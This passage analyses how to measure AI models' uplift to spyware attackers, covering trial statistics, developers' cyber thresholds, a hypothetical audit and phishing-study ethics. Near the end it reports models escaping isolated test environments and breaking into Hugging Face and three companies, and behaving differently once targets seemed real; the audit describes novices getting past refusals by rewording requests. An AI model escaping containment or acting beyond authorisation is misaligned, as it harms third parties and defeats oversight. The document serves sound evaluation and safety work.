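*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) uses this kind of average, called restricted mean survival time. People with model access spent about 15% less time on a cell-culture task than people with only the internet (p = 0.02), but the two groups took almost the same time on molecular cloning. These results don't apply to hacking, but a cyber trial could use the same method.

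A trial with a fixed number of tasks can miss the last kind of gain. Suppose an operator succeeds with half of all targets and needs 40 minutes for each, with or without a model. If everyone in the trial gets four targets, neither the success rate nor the time per target will show any uplift. But if an operator using the model has to pay attention for only four of those 40 minutes, one person could in principle handle ten targets at once. In eight hours that would be 120 targets instead of 12, and 60 successes instead of six.

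To detect this, evaluators can give people more tasks than they can finish, let them work on several at once, and count their successes after a fixed period. They should also record how much attention each task took. This matters most for hack-for-hire firms.

The Hack The Box contest, which set 36 challenges over 72 hours, came closer to this design. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks in the same period, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams. However, Help Net Security reports that the advantage in solve rate was largest among lower-ranked teams. Both accounts may be right, because solve rate and output per hour are different measures, but they lead to opposite conclusions about who gains most. The organiser also sells training to the companies that would act on the results,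 as the title of Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* suggests. A randomised version would be much stronger evidence.

### When the model acts alone

After the RAND trial, some of the same researchers gave its challenges to AI agents, using Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Their instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the human supervisor mainly dealt with stuck processes. In the trial, people working for up to eight hours with 2025 chatbots had almost never solved the harder challenges.

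The result makes the trial's small and uncertain uplift a poor guide to what a novice could do only a few months later. It doesn't show how much of the change came from better models, because the researchers also replaced a chatbot with an agent that can run commands itself. Testing an older model as an agent, or a newer one as a chatbot, would help separate the two effects. In at least one case, a model also used progress that a different model had left on the target system, so evaluators should restore every target to its original state between runs.

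If an agent can do the whole task, researchers can no longer learn much about who is dangerous by comparing novices with experts. They can still use an uplift trial to test whether people can do what the agent leaves to them. Some people may fail to install the agent, give up after a refusal, or not realise that an attack has failed.

The trial should include a third condition in which the model works without human help. If people with the model succeed 60% of the time and the model alone succeeds 80% of the time, human involvement is lowering the success rate, and 80% is a better estimate of the danger. If the model alone succeeds only 30% of the time, human skill still contributes to success.

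*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices working with and without language models on computer-based biology tasks. Novices' accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them, or about three and a half times as high. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds. Novices with models often came close to or exceeded the accuracy of the models alone.

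Public hacking contests offer another comparison, and Anthropic has entered Claude in several to measure it against human competitors. Entering a contest costs less than recruiting a control group, but contestants are more skilled and motivated than the beginners in many threat models.

### Small samples, fast learners and outdated models

Hacking trials take up a lot of each participant's time, which limits how many people can take part. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) describes three two-day hacking experiments without AI, which 19, 20 and 22 people completed. With 20 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to about 47%, but it would usually miss a rise to 30%. Paskov and colleagues discussed studies on many topics with practitioners, and those studies had a median of 110 participants.

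Evaluators can get more information from the same participants by scoring each step of an attack and by having everyone work both with and without the model. They can also test participants' skill beforehand and account for it in the analysis. These methods help most when people differ widely in ability, as they usually do in hacking.

Researchers disagree about how much statistical certainty to demand. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a threshold of p = 0.005 for new causal claims instead of the usual 0.05. In the example with 71 novices per group, the stricter threshold would require about 120 per group. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for detailed descriptions of how people work with a model instead of formal hypothesis tests. Such descriptions can show where beginners get stuck and how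 the model helps them continue. But a developer who claims that a model adds little needs an estimate with a narrow interval, which descriptions can't provide. A strict p-value threshold doesn't help with that claim either, because it makes a real danger easier to dismiss as statistically insignificant.

The model's benefit is harder to measure when participants in either group learn quickly. People in the control group may learn enough from web searches during a long trial to narrow the gap between the groups, while people with the model may become much better at using it after the trial ends. Evaluators can report results separately for the first and last hours, or invite some participants back after a few months of practice. Unlike a single average, either method would show whether the gain is growing.

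New models can also appear faster than trial results. The RAND trial began in September 2025, and its results came out in late May 2026. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Newer models have since exceeded that pace, Help Net Security reported. At the 4.7-month rate, the length would have grown almost fourfold between the start of the trial and the publication of its results.

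Evaluators can shorten the delay by reusing a trial's tasks. Once people have attempted them, a new model can try the same tasks alone within days, as the agents did with RAND's challenges. If it does much better than people did with the old model, the old uplift estimate is out of date, and the evaluator can run a small new trial on the tasks where the change was largest. Practitioners also suggested shared libraries of tasks and guaranteed access to fixed model versions throughout a trial.

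The control results go out of date as search engines include more AI and people get better at using it. A new trial therefore needs at least a few new control participants. If they do about as well as the original control group, the evaluator has some reason to keep using the older results.

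## Setting thresholds and judging the results

Before using test scores to decide whether to release a model, someone has to decide how much ability is too dangerous without extra protection. They then have to judge whether the scores show that the model has that much. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add protections or hold back a model. Several large developers have published thresholds for hacking, but they wrote them with disasters in mind, so the thresholds only partly apply to spyware.

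### OpenAI's two cyber thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. Each has two conditions, and a model reaches the threshold by meeting either one. Some of the conditions mention "hardened" targets, which are those whose owners have closed known weaknesses and turned on defences.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| First condition | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Finds flaws and writes working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems, without human help |
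| Second condition | Automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations | Devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal |
| What OpenAI has to do | Protect the model against theft, and add safeguards against misuse before outside release | Halt development until it has specified protections that meet a Critical standard |

At High, OpenAI also has to guard against harmful actions by the model itself before using it widely inside the company.

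Neither threshold contains a number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post, calls the wording of High "pretty vague" and points out that models might give human attackers an enormous boost before the models automate anything. For example, operators at a hack-for-hire firm might each be able to talk to ten targets at once. The post calls Critical "extremely high". OpenAI announced that a model had reached Critical less than 17 months after publishing the threshold.

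The thresholds are meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The infection of 45 journalists' devices falls far below that. A model that could build exploit chains for a spyware vendor would probably still reach the High threshold, because the same skill can be used in larger attacks, but a model that only helped abusive partners hide an app would not.

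The forum post is more optimistic about hosted models, whose developers can withdraw them. It argues that small-scale misuse will probably happen and attract notice before large-scale misuse does, so the stakes are relatively low. This argument is more convincing for attacks that disrupt hospitals or banks than for spyware. Spyware is designed to go unnoticed, and many of its users want only one target.

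### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the European Union

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten that February as version 3.0, has no cyber threshold, and the three updates that Anthropic (2026) lists up to late May didn't add one. Two of the policy's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems, and one concerns the automation of research. Anthropic restricts the policy to catastrophic risks and deals with other misuse through its usage rules. The company can still hold back a model that is good at hacking, but outsiders have no published threshold to check that decision against.

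Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework includes a cyber threshold. A model reaches the critical level when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. This threshold is based on uplift, whereas OpenAI's is mostly based on what a model can do by itself. An evaluator could therefore reach different verdicts under the two thresholds on a model that made skilled people much faster but couldn't finish an attack alone.

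The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models lists cyber offence among the risks that companies have to assess, but each company defines its own risk tiers. OpenAI sets out its tiers in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also covers its duties under Californian law. Tier 2 resembles the High level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* but adds that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". Tier 3 repeats the wording of the Critical level. The *Frontier Governance Framework* counts an incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That threshold is much lower than the one in the *Preparedness Framework*, but still far above the harm in most spyware cases.

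### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI began preparing for its "High" level of cybersecurity risk before any model had reached it. GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. After that, OpenAI planned as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did this as a precaution and had not determined that the model had definitely crossed the threshold.

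On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in GPT-6 Astra. By 1 September it had enough evidence to name Astra as its first Critical model. The most important evidence about spyware came from tests led by human experts. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them to escape the sandbox and run commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also found flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to gain full control from an ordinary account.

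Those are several of the links that a spyware vendor pays for, and together they go further than the browser exploit Irregular found with the sandbox turned off. But OpenAI doesn't name the browser or operating system, or report how many attempts or how much expert guidance the chains took. The results also don't show that Astra could do the same on a phone.

Because Astra was labelled Critical, OpenAI reserved its most advanced security work for a small group of testers, followed by approved defenders, but still planned a general release with safeguards. On a set of attempts to get round its refusals, Astra declined 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That reduces the share that get through from 41% to 8.5%, although an attacker can keep trying. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may mistakenly stop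 legitimate tasks, including some that have nothing to do with security.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The 2025 framework calls for a halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified suitable protections, but it doesn't set the standard those protections have to meet. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the document in mid-August. Two weeks later it judged Astra by the old wording. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test. It restarted its largest held-back training run on 28 August, four days before announcing the Critical rating. OpenAI says its new requirements were in place by then, but there is no published Critical standard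 to compare them with.

On 5 November OpenAI also gave a Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws. It had rated the previous version, GPT-5.6 Cyber, High. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Many of these flaws may not be reachable on an Android phone. At first, only selected Daybreak Red customers could use the model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes Daybreak Red as the access level for authorised work such as checking exploits, and Daybreak Blue as the level meant for most defenders.

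OpenAI has no cyber level above Critical. Astra and a model trained specifically for exploit work now have the same rating, so the rating can't show which is more dangerous or whether the next model is even more dangerous.

### Where lures fall

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a separate category until April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) describes the change as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, such as laws on labelling AI content, and that persuasion didn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm. It planned to deal with persuasion through its usage rules, its instructions for model behaviour and investigations of misuse.

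Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, found this unconvincing. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* he accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society. But he argues that even a prepared society couldn't cope with a model at the old Critical level, which could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests or beliefs. He adds that such a framework is meant to track risks long before they become problems.

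Mowshowitz has the better argument about extreme persuasion, because a developer that stops measuring an ability will have little warning when it becomes dangerous. The dispute matters less for spyware, though. By his description, even the old High level meant roughly the ability to change opinion across a whole country. A model could write excellent lures for individual activists and remain far below that level, so restoring the category would not have set a threshold that covered lures.

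Lures also fail some of the five criteria OpenAI uses to decide what to track. The harm has to be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with older tools, and either immediate or irreversible. Spear phishing is plausible, and researchers can measure it with field experiments. But a single successful lure isn't severe in OpenAI's sense, and people wrote effective ones long before language models.

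OpenAI studies social engineering, or deceiving people into giving an attacker access, without setting a threshold for it. It includes social engineering under "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out a long operation without human direction. Under the European code, OpenAI defines harmful manipulation in terms of influence campaigns and elections, and it prefers to handle these by monitoring use after release. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a manipulation threshold, but it requires harm on a severe scale.

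An evaluator could still argue that lures count towards High if they remove a bottleneck to scaling up attacks, as they might for a group that runs hundreds of conversations with too few operators. But a developer that tests only exploits won't detect this effect. Anyone auditing a model for spear phishing will probably have to set their own threshold.

### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

Easy and hard tests support different conclusions. A model that can't trigger a known flaw when given the source code almost certainly can't build an exploit chain from unknown flaws. Failing such an easy test is therefore good evidence of safety, provided the testers tried hard enough to elicit the capability, but passing it shows very little. Success on a hard test, such as breaking into an up-to-date phone, is strong evidence of danger, but failure may only mean that the tester gave up too soon.

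OpenAI makes the same point about its own tests, some of which can help rule out a threshold but can't establish that a model has reached it. This explains the order of the Astra announcements. In August the tests no longer ruled out Critical, and three weeks later the experts' exploit chains showed that the model had reached it. In between, the cautious choice was to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

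A model that fails every attempt in a test may still have a success rate well above zero. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest success rate still reasonably compatible with the result, which is about 3/*n*. After 30 failures in 30 attempts, the true rate could therefore be as high as about 10%, which is enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

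| True success rate | Chance of no success in 30 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 3% | 40% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 5% |

To claim with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 attempts without a success. At $204 each, the average cost of a Mythos Preview run on ExploitBench, those attempts would cost about $61,000. Testing one phone 300 times gives a good estimate for that phone only. Testing 300 phones once each covers a range of targets, but leaves each phone's result to chance. Ten attempts on each of 30 phones give less certainty than 300 independent attempts would, and the same is true of repeated answers to one request in a refusal test.

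### Fixing the rule before the test

Whoever sets the threshold should do so before seeing any scores. Otherwise a developer that wants to release a model on schedule can see that it scored 38% and then decide that a 40% success rate is acceptable.

OpenAI partly follows this principle. Before running its automated tests, it chooses a score that indicates a model may have reached a threshold. If a model passes that score, an internal committee can call for a deeper investigation or recommend safeguards, and company leaders make the final decision. The committee also considers other evidence, such as how sound the test was. This is sensible because a release shouldn't depend on a faulty benchmark, but it also makes it possible to explain away an unwelcome result.

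In October 2024, Anthropic replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. Its reasons were that tests chosen in advance may miss new dangers or raise an alarm too early, and that its most accurate tests kept changing. The weakness of this approach is that it can rely on subjective judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

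An evaluator can combine the two approaches by publishing the attacker, the outcome and the limit in advance while remaining free to improve the test. After the first results, changes should only make the rule stricter, unless someone with no stake in the release approves loosening it.

### Ceilings, margins and repeat tests

A benchmark that a model solves completely can't rule out greater ability. When Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, OpenAI also worried that the model had seen some of the flaws or their solutions during training. It built a replacement with 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. Those two finds are stronger evidence against memorisation than any score on known flaws.

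Twenty flaws are a small sample for measuring progress, however. If a model exploits ten of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 30% to 70%. The replacement will also become less useful as newer models train on reports about the same flaws, so evaluators need to keep adding new tasks and never publish some of them.

A safety margin is the gap between the score that triggers an alarm and the level of ability that would be dangerous. Its size should depend on how fast models improve and how often the evaluator tests them. Suppose an evaluator decides that a model able to complete 40-hour hacking tasks alone would be dangerous, and tests every six months. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which means it grows about 2.4-fold between tests. The alarm threshold should therefore be about 16.5 hours (40/2.42).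 If better tools could double the length of task the model can complete again, the threshold should be about eight hours.

Nobody can calculate such a margin with much confidence. Anthropic's first policy included a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale. A year later the company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer and that its methods couldn't predict it reliably. OpenAI uses a simpler margin when it treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it can't rule that out. This requires no forecast, but it becomes less informative as models improve, because eventually every new model gets the same label.

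Testing also has to continue after release. OpenAI retests when it makes a major change to how people can use a model, such as letting them train it further or download its parameters. It also retests small updates that bring an unexpectedly large jump in ability. Detecting such a jump requires some testing of every update, so a developer can run a short, cheap set of tasks on each version and repeat the full audit when the scores jump. Changes to filters or system prompts call for new refusal tests even if the model stays the same.

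Anthropic reports on the risks of its models every three to six months and does an additional assessment when it releases a much more capable model. That schedule could miss changes other people make, such as a new tool that makes an old model better at writing exploits. OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound partly for this reason.

### Comparing with models anyone can download

A developer may argue that its model adds little danger because attackers can already download a similar one. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the leading open-weight models can.

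If that gap holds, open-weight models matched February's best closed models between June and September 2026, and will match September's between January and April 2027. Refusing to help with tasks that open-weight models already do well won't stop a spyware vendor. This is a serious objection to judging each model in isolation.

But a delay of several months has value because it lets defenders fix flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. Attackers then can't use those flaws against updated devices. In the case of GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI reported 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla began to release fixes.

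The comparison also has to fit the attacker. An open-weight model with strong cyber skills may need expensive hardware and someone who can set it up. An abusive partner with a phone and a chatbot app has neither, so a closed model's strong safeguards can be an obstacle for that person even when an open-weight model has the same ability. For a fair comparison, the evaluator should also put equal effort into both models. If the evaluator tests the closed model with its standard safeguards but gives the open-weight model expert tuning, the closed model will look harmless.

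More seriously, companies can justify a release by pointing to a competitor's. Anthropic cites this competition as a reason for rewriting its policy, since a developer that pauses alone might let less careful ones set the pace. The rewritten policy commits Anthropic to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, but not whenever a model seems dangerous. If Anthropic relies on a comparison with competitors for a major decision, it has to explain the comparison publicly, admit when the absolute risk is high, and get approval from its board and an independent trust.

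OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must confirm this rigorously, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition is weak when the other model is open-weight and has no effective safeguards, because almost any filter is more protective than none. In that case the main constraint is the condition about overall risk, and checking it requires a kind of uplift estimate that the field rarely has.

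A fixed baseline avoids this slide. For biological weapons, OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so later releases by competitors can't make a dangerous model look harmless. But this comparison becomes less useful for a release decision as time passes, so an evaluator should also report the gain over today's free models.

### From test results to a verdict

In a hypothetical audit, a developer wants to release a model through a consumer app. The evaluator is concerned about an abusive partner who can't program, can unlock the target's phone, and wants to read the target's messages for a month without detection. This attacker can use the app and any free software found through a search engine.

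Before testing, the evaluator sets the threshold at 5 percentage points of uplift, measured as the increase in the share of novices who produce a working hidden implant. The model crosses the threshold if the whole 95% confidence interval for uplift lies above 5 points. The evaluator will report that the model adds little only if the whole interval lies below 5 points. If the interval includes 5 points, the result is inconclusive.

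| Test | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses requests for hidden phone software | App | 184 of 200 (92%) |
| Writes a working hidden implant without human help | Safeguards off | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Builds an exploit chain for an up-to-date phone | Safeguards off | 0 of 30 |
| Gets clicks on tailored lures | Safeguards off | 44 of 400 (11%) |
| Same lure test with a free open-weight model | No safeguards | 40 of 400 (10%) |
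| Novices who produce a working hidden implant | App | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Novices doing the same without the app | Search and free software | 8 of 80 (10%) |

The exploit and lure results don't matter for this attacker, who already has the phone. The refusal rate looks reassuring, but the novices evidently got help by rewording their requests or splitting them up. Their uplift is 20 percentage points, with an interval from about 8 to 32, so the evaluator could write:

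> The tested version of the app gives substantial help to a person with no programming skill who wants to put hidden spyware on a phone they can unlock. With the app, 30% of novices succeeded, compared with 10% using a search engine and free software. The 20-point difference (95% interval 8 to 32) exceeds the 5-point limit we set before testing. This gain occurred even though the app refused 92% of direct requests. We advise against release until the developer has added protections and a repeat trial indicates that they work. This verdict covers only the phones we tested and expires after six months, or sooner if the developer changes the model, its filters or its system prompt.

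Ruling out a gain from the app would take a larger trial than detecting one did. If new protections removed the entire gain and both groups of 80 had a success rate of 10%, the interval for the difference would run from about −9 to 9 points, which is too wide to rule out a gain of 5 points. The evaluator would need about 280 novices in each group to rule out a gain of that size, even if the observed difference were zero.

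The same results lead to different verdicts for other attackers. A spyware vendor wants an exploit chain for an up-to-date phone and can make hundreds of attempts. For this case, suppose the evaluator had decided in advance to rule out danger only if the success rate was below 1% per attempt. The 30 failures are consistent with a rate of almost 10%, so the test can't rule out serious help to a vendor. The evaluator could run another 270 attempts, or recommend treating the model as dangerous in the meantime.

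| Attacker | Result that matters most | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive partner | Uplift of 20 points (8 to 32) | Threshold crossed |
| Spyware vendor | No exploit chain in 30 attempts | Danger not ruled out |
| Hack-for-hire firm | Lures 1 point better than a free model's (−3 to 5) | No clear gain in clicks; saving in staff time unknown |

The hack-for-hire firm mostly wants to save its operators' time, which this audit didn't measure. The results therefore don't show that the model would be harmless in such a firm's hands, even though the model's lures did about as well as the free model's.

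The choice of comparison can also change the verdict in the abusive-partner case. If the control group had used a good open-weight model and 20 of its 80 members had succeeded, the measured uplift would have been 5 points, with an interval from about −9 to 19. Under the rule, the result would then have been inconclusive instead of showing that the app crossed the threshold. The evaluator would first have to establish that people like the abusive partner could get the open-weight model running without help. Otherwise, the control group would represent a more capable attacker than the one in the threat model.

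## Consent, containment, law and publication

In the hypothetical audit of the consumer app, evaluators would send 800 lures, ask 160 novices to try to build spyware, and let a model without safeguards write exploits. Any of these steps could harm people who never agreed to take part, and some could break the law. Evaluators can warn recipients, close off networks or keep results secret, but these precautions affect what a test can measure and what outsiders can check.

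### Consent and warnings

Many computing researchers take their ethical principles from the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It extends the rules for medical and behavioural research to computer studies, in which a researcher can affect thousands of people without meeting them. It has four principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide whether to take part, normally through informed consent, and protecting those less able to decide. Beneficence means keeping harm low and weighing it against the likely benefits. Justice means sharing burdens and benefits fairly and not picking people merely because they are easy to reach. Respect for law and public interest means obeying the law and being open about methods and results.

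A phishing test conflicts with informed consent because someone who has agreed to receive a particular lure will recognise it. US research rules let an ethics board waive or alter the consent requirement if the risk is minimal, the study would otherwise be impracticable, and the change doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. Researchers usually debrief participants afterwards by explaining the deception.

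A general warning is a compromise that changes the result. The university's administration and staff council required Czybik and colleagues to warn staff, and the warning may have distorted the comparison between lures as well as lowering the click rates. Suppose 12% of unwarned people would click on a generic email and 18% on a tailored one, a ratio of 1.5. If a warning stops half the clicks on generic emails but only a third of those on tailored ones, the rates drop to 6% and 12%, and the ratio rises to 2.

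Asking people to consent to simulated phishing makes them look out for it. Researchers can weaken this effect by asking months ahead and not saying when the lure will arrive. Most people will have stopped looking out for it by then. But those who refuse may be warier than those who agree, so the click rate among volunteers will probably be higher than it would be for everyone asked.

### Three ways to treat recipients

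| | Czybik and colleagues | Heiding and colleagues | Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People profiled | University staff | Recruited volunteers | 200 Instagram users |
| Their consent | No individual consent | Agreed to "targeted marketing emails" | None reported |
| Lures sent to them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Debriefing | Yes | Yes | Not for the Instagram users |

The training at Braunschweig was mandatory, and staff could not withdraw from it. The administration and the staff council, an elected body that represents employees, approved it. The data-protection officers of both institutions approved the handling of personal data. Neither institution has an ethics board, and Czybik and colleagues say this is common in Europe. The researchers read every tailored email before sending it and debriefed the staff a week after the last one.

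The main argument for this arrangement is that the staff would have received simulated phishing anyway, so the experiment added little risk. An elected council can also bargain with an employer more effectively than one employee can. This council insisted on anonymous click data so that nobody would suffer for a mistake.

Ordinary phishing training doesn't involve searching the web for each employee and having a model write a profile of them. The paper records that the council approved the training and agreed to make it mandatory, which is weaker support for the profiling. Czybik and colleagues argue that they couldn't allow withdrawal without recording who had clicked. This is true of withdrawal after the experiment, but staff could have opted out of profiling beforehand and received a generic email instead. Because they would have opted out before anyone clicked, the clicks would have stayed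 anonymous. The university's ban on opting out of training needn't have prevented this, since they would still have been trained. The researchers advise against using their design as a general template.

Heiding and colleagues asked each volunteer for consent through a sign-up form that described the study in detail but did not mention phishing or click tracking. They judged this deception necessary because the truth would have made participants suspicious. The volunteers could still decide whether to receive emails from the study, and no employer was involved. However, a person who accepts marketing emails might object to a message designed to fool them, so the consent covered only part of what happened.

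The two experiments also handled clicks differently. Heiding and colleagues gave each participant a personal link and recorded when that person clicked. Such records let researchers delete one person's data on request, but they also form a list of who fell for the lure. An employer could misuse that list more easily than researchers who have no power over the participants.

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues sent nothing to the people they profiled. They accept that testing lures on the targets would give the strongest evidence, but write that such experiments raise ethical concerns and fall outside controlled research. This is too broad as a general rule, because the two university experiments tested lures on their targets under controls. The objection is more convincing for these particular emails, because some of them fake romantic interest or exploit grief and stress, and a debriefing can't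 easily undo the distress such messages cause.

Consent was still a problem even though the researchers sent nothing. They chose 200 public Instagram accounts at random, collected 3,268 posts and had GPT-4o describe the pictures. They defend this by saying that the users had made the posts public. People who share holiday photographs publicly may still object to a company's model using them to plan a deception. The 70 people who rated the emails did give informed consent, in a study that an ethics board had approved.

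At Braunschweig, local models processed the staff's data, partly because the university required this for privacy, but the web searches still sent email addresses to Google. Using local models probably lowered the measured click rate, because they were weaker than commercial ones.

### Journalists and activists as test subjects

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues apply three of the Menlo principles in their ethics discussion but leave out justice, which matters a great deal in choosing whom to test. Researchers can easily reach university staff, but spyware buyers often target journalists, activists and politicians. If researchers test only convenient groups, those likely targets will have less evidence about their own risk than people who face less danger.

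A simulated attack could also harm these people more than it would harm university staff. A journalist who believes it is real may warn sources, wipe a phone or cancel a trip. Mostafa Al-A'sar took his suspicious link to Access Now's helpline, whose staff would have had to spend time on a simulated one too. The researchers would hold profiles of activists and a record of which approaches worked on them. A hostile government would want that record, and might steal it or demand it through a court.

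Testing only journalists who consent may produce little scientific evidence. Suppose 50 journalists agree to take part and five click. The 95% confidence interval for the click rate would run from about 4% to 21%, which is too wide to show whether journalists are more or less vulnerable than the staff at Braunschweig. A larger test without consent would give a more precise estimate, but it would deceive people who have good reason to fear deception.

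Researchers should never send lures to journalists or activists who haven't individually agreed to simulated phishing. An editor's approval isn't enough, because employees may feel unable to object, and sources and relatives can also be harmed. With individual consent, a small experiment can be justified if an organisation the participants trust runs it, the helplines know about it, and no lure impersonates a real colleague or source. Researchers should first try a safer design, such as asking people who have received real lures to rate messages written for invented colleagues.

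### Tests that reached real organisations

Cyber tests can harm organisations unconnected with the research. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment and had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had reached the internet from a third party's test environment, or while interacting with it, and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

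Accounts of the cause differ. Fortune (2026) wrote that the Claude models "broke out" of the environment, while *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) attributed the access to a misconfigured test. The difference matters because checking the network settings before a run can reveal an open connection, but it won't stop a model that finds an unknown flaw in the isolation software. That requires a second barrier outside that software.

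The incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Each was working on a different capture-the-flag exercise, in which the solver breaks into a computer to find hidden text. All three wrongly assumed that they were still in a simulation, and Paganini adds that they behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. Evaluators therefore can't rely on a model to notice that it has left the test and stop. Telling it that every target is fictional may even make it more likely to dismiss evidence that a target is real.

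Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found six that were affected, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. That is about one in 23,500. The rate was much higher on AISI's ranges, where models took unauthorised actions on the internet in ten of the 122 runs, or 8% (95% confidence interval about 5% to 14%).

Anthropic counted runs in which a model got into a real organisation's systems, while AISI counted forbidden actions, which need not include a successful break-in. The figures therefore don't show that AISI's ranges were thousands of times less secure. The runs also aren't independent, because one mistake in a test environment can affect every run that uses it, so Anthropic's low rate would do little to reassure someone setting up a new environment.

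The speed of the review suggests that the evidence was already in Anthropic's records. The earliest incident dated from April, but the company began its review on 23 July and had identified all three by the next day, Mexico Business News reported. It suspended all cyber evaluations on 23 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. An automatic alert for traffic to outside addresses might have revealed the problem months earlier.

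Paganini reported that Anthropic has since tightened its evaluation controls and monitoring, and has encouraged other developers to review their own records. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", even though another organisation had supplied the environment. This is sensible because when two organisations share a test, each may assume the other has checked the network.

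Before a run, evaluators can block all outside connections by default, then test the block by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment themselves. They can give invented companies web addresses ending in ".test" or ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. Someone outside the environment should be able to cut the connection without the model's cooperation. After the run, evaluators should check the network logs as well as the model's own account of what it did.

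A model tested in complete isolation may do worse than it would for an attacker, because it can't read documentation or download ordinary software. Evaluators can copy the necessary software and documents into the closed network. If they leave something out, failure on a task that requires it is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### Unauthorised access

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has a similar offence for people who know that their access is unauthorised. Evaluators who attack their own phones or an isolated network have permission to do so. To test someone else's system, they need written permission from everyone whose equipment the test may touch. A website's owner, for instance, can't authorise an attack on the cloud company that hosts it.

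An accidental breach by a model doesn't fit these offences well, because both depend on what a person intended or knew. Evaluators who honestly believed a network was closed would have a much better defence than those who carried on after seeing traffic to a real company. The organisation whose systems were breached might still sue them for negligence.

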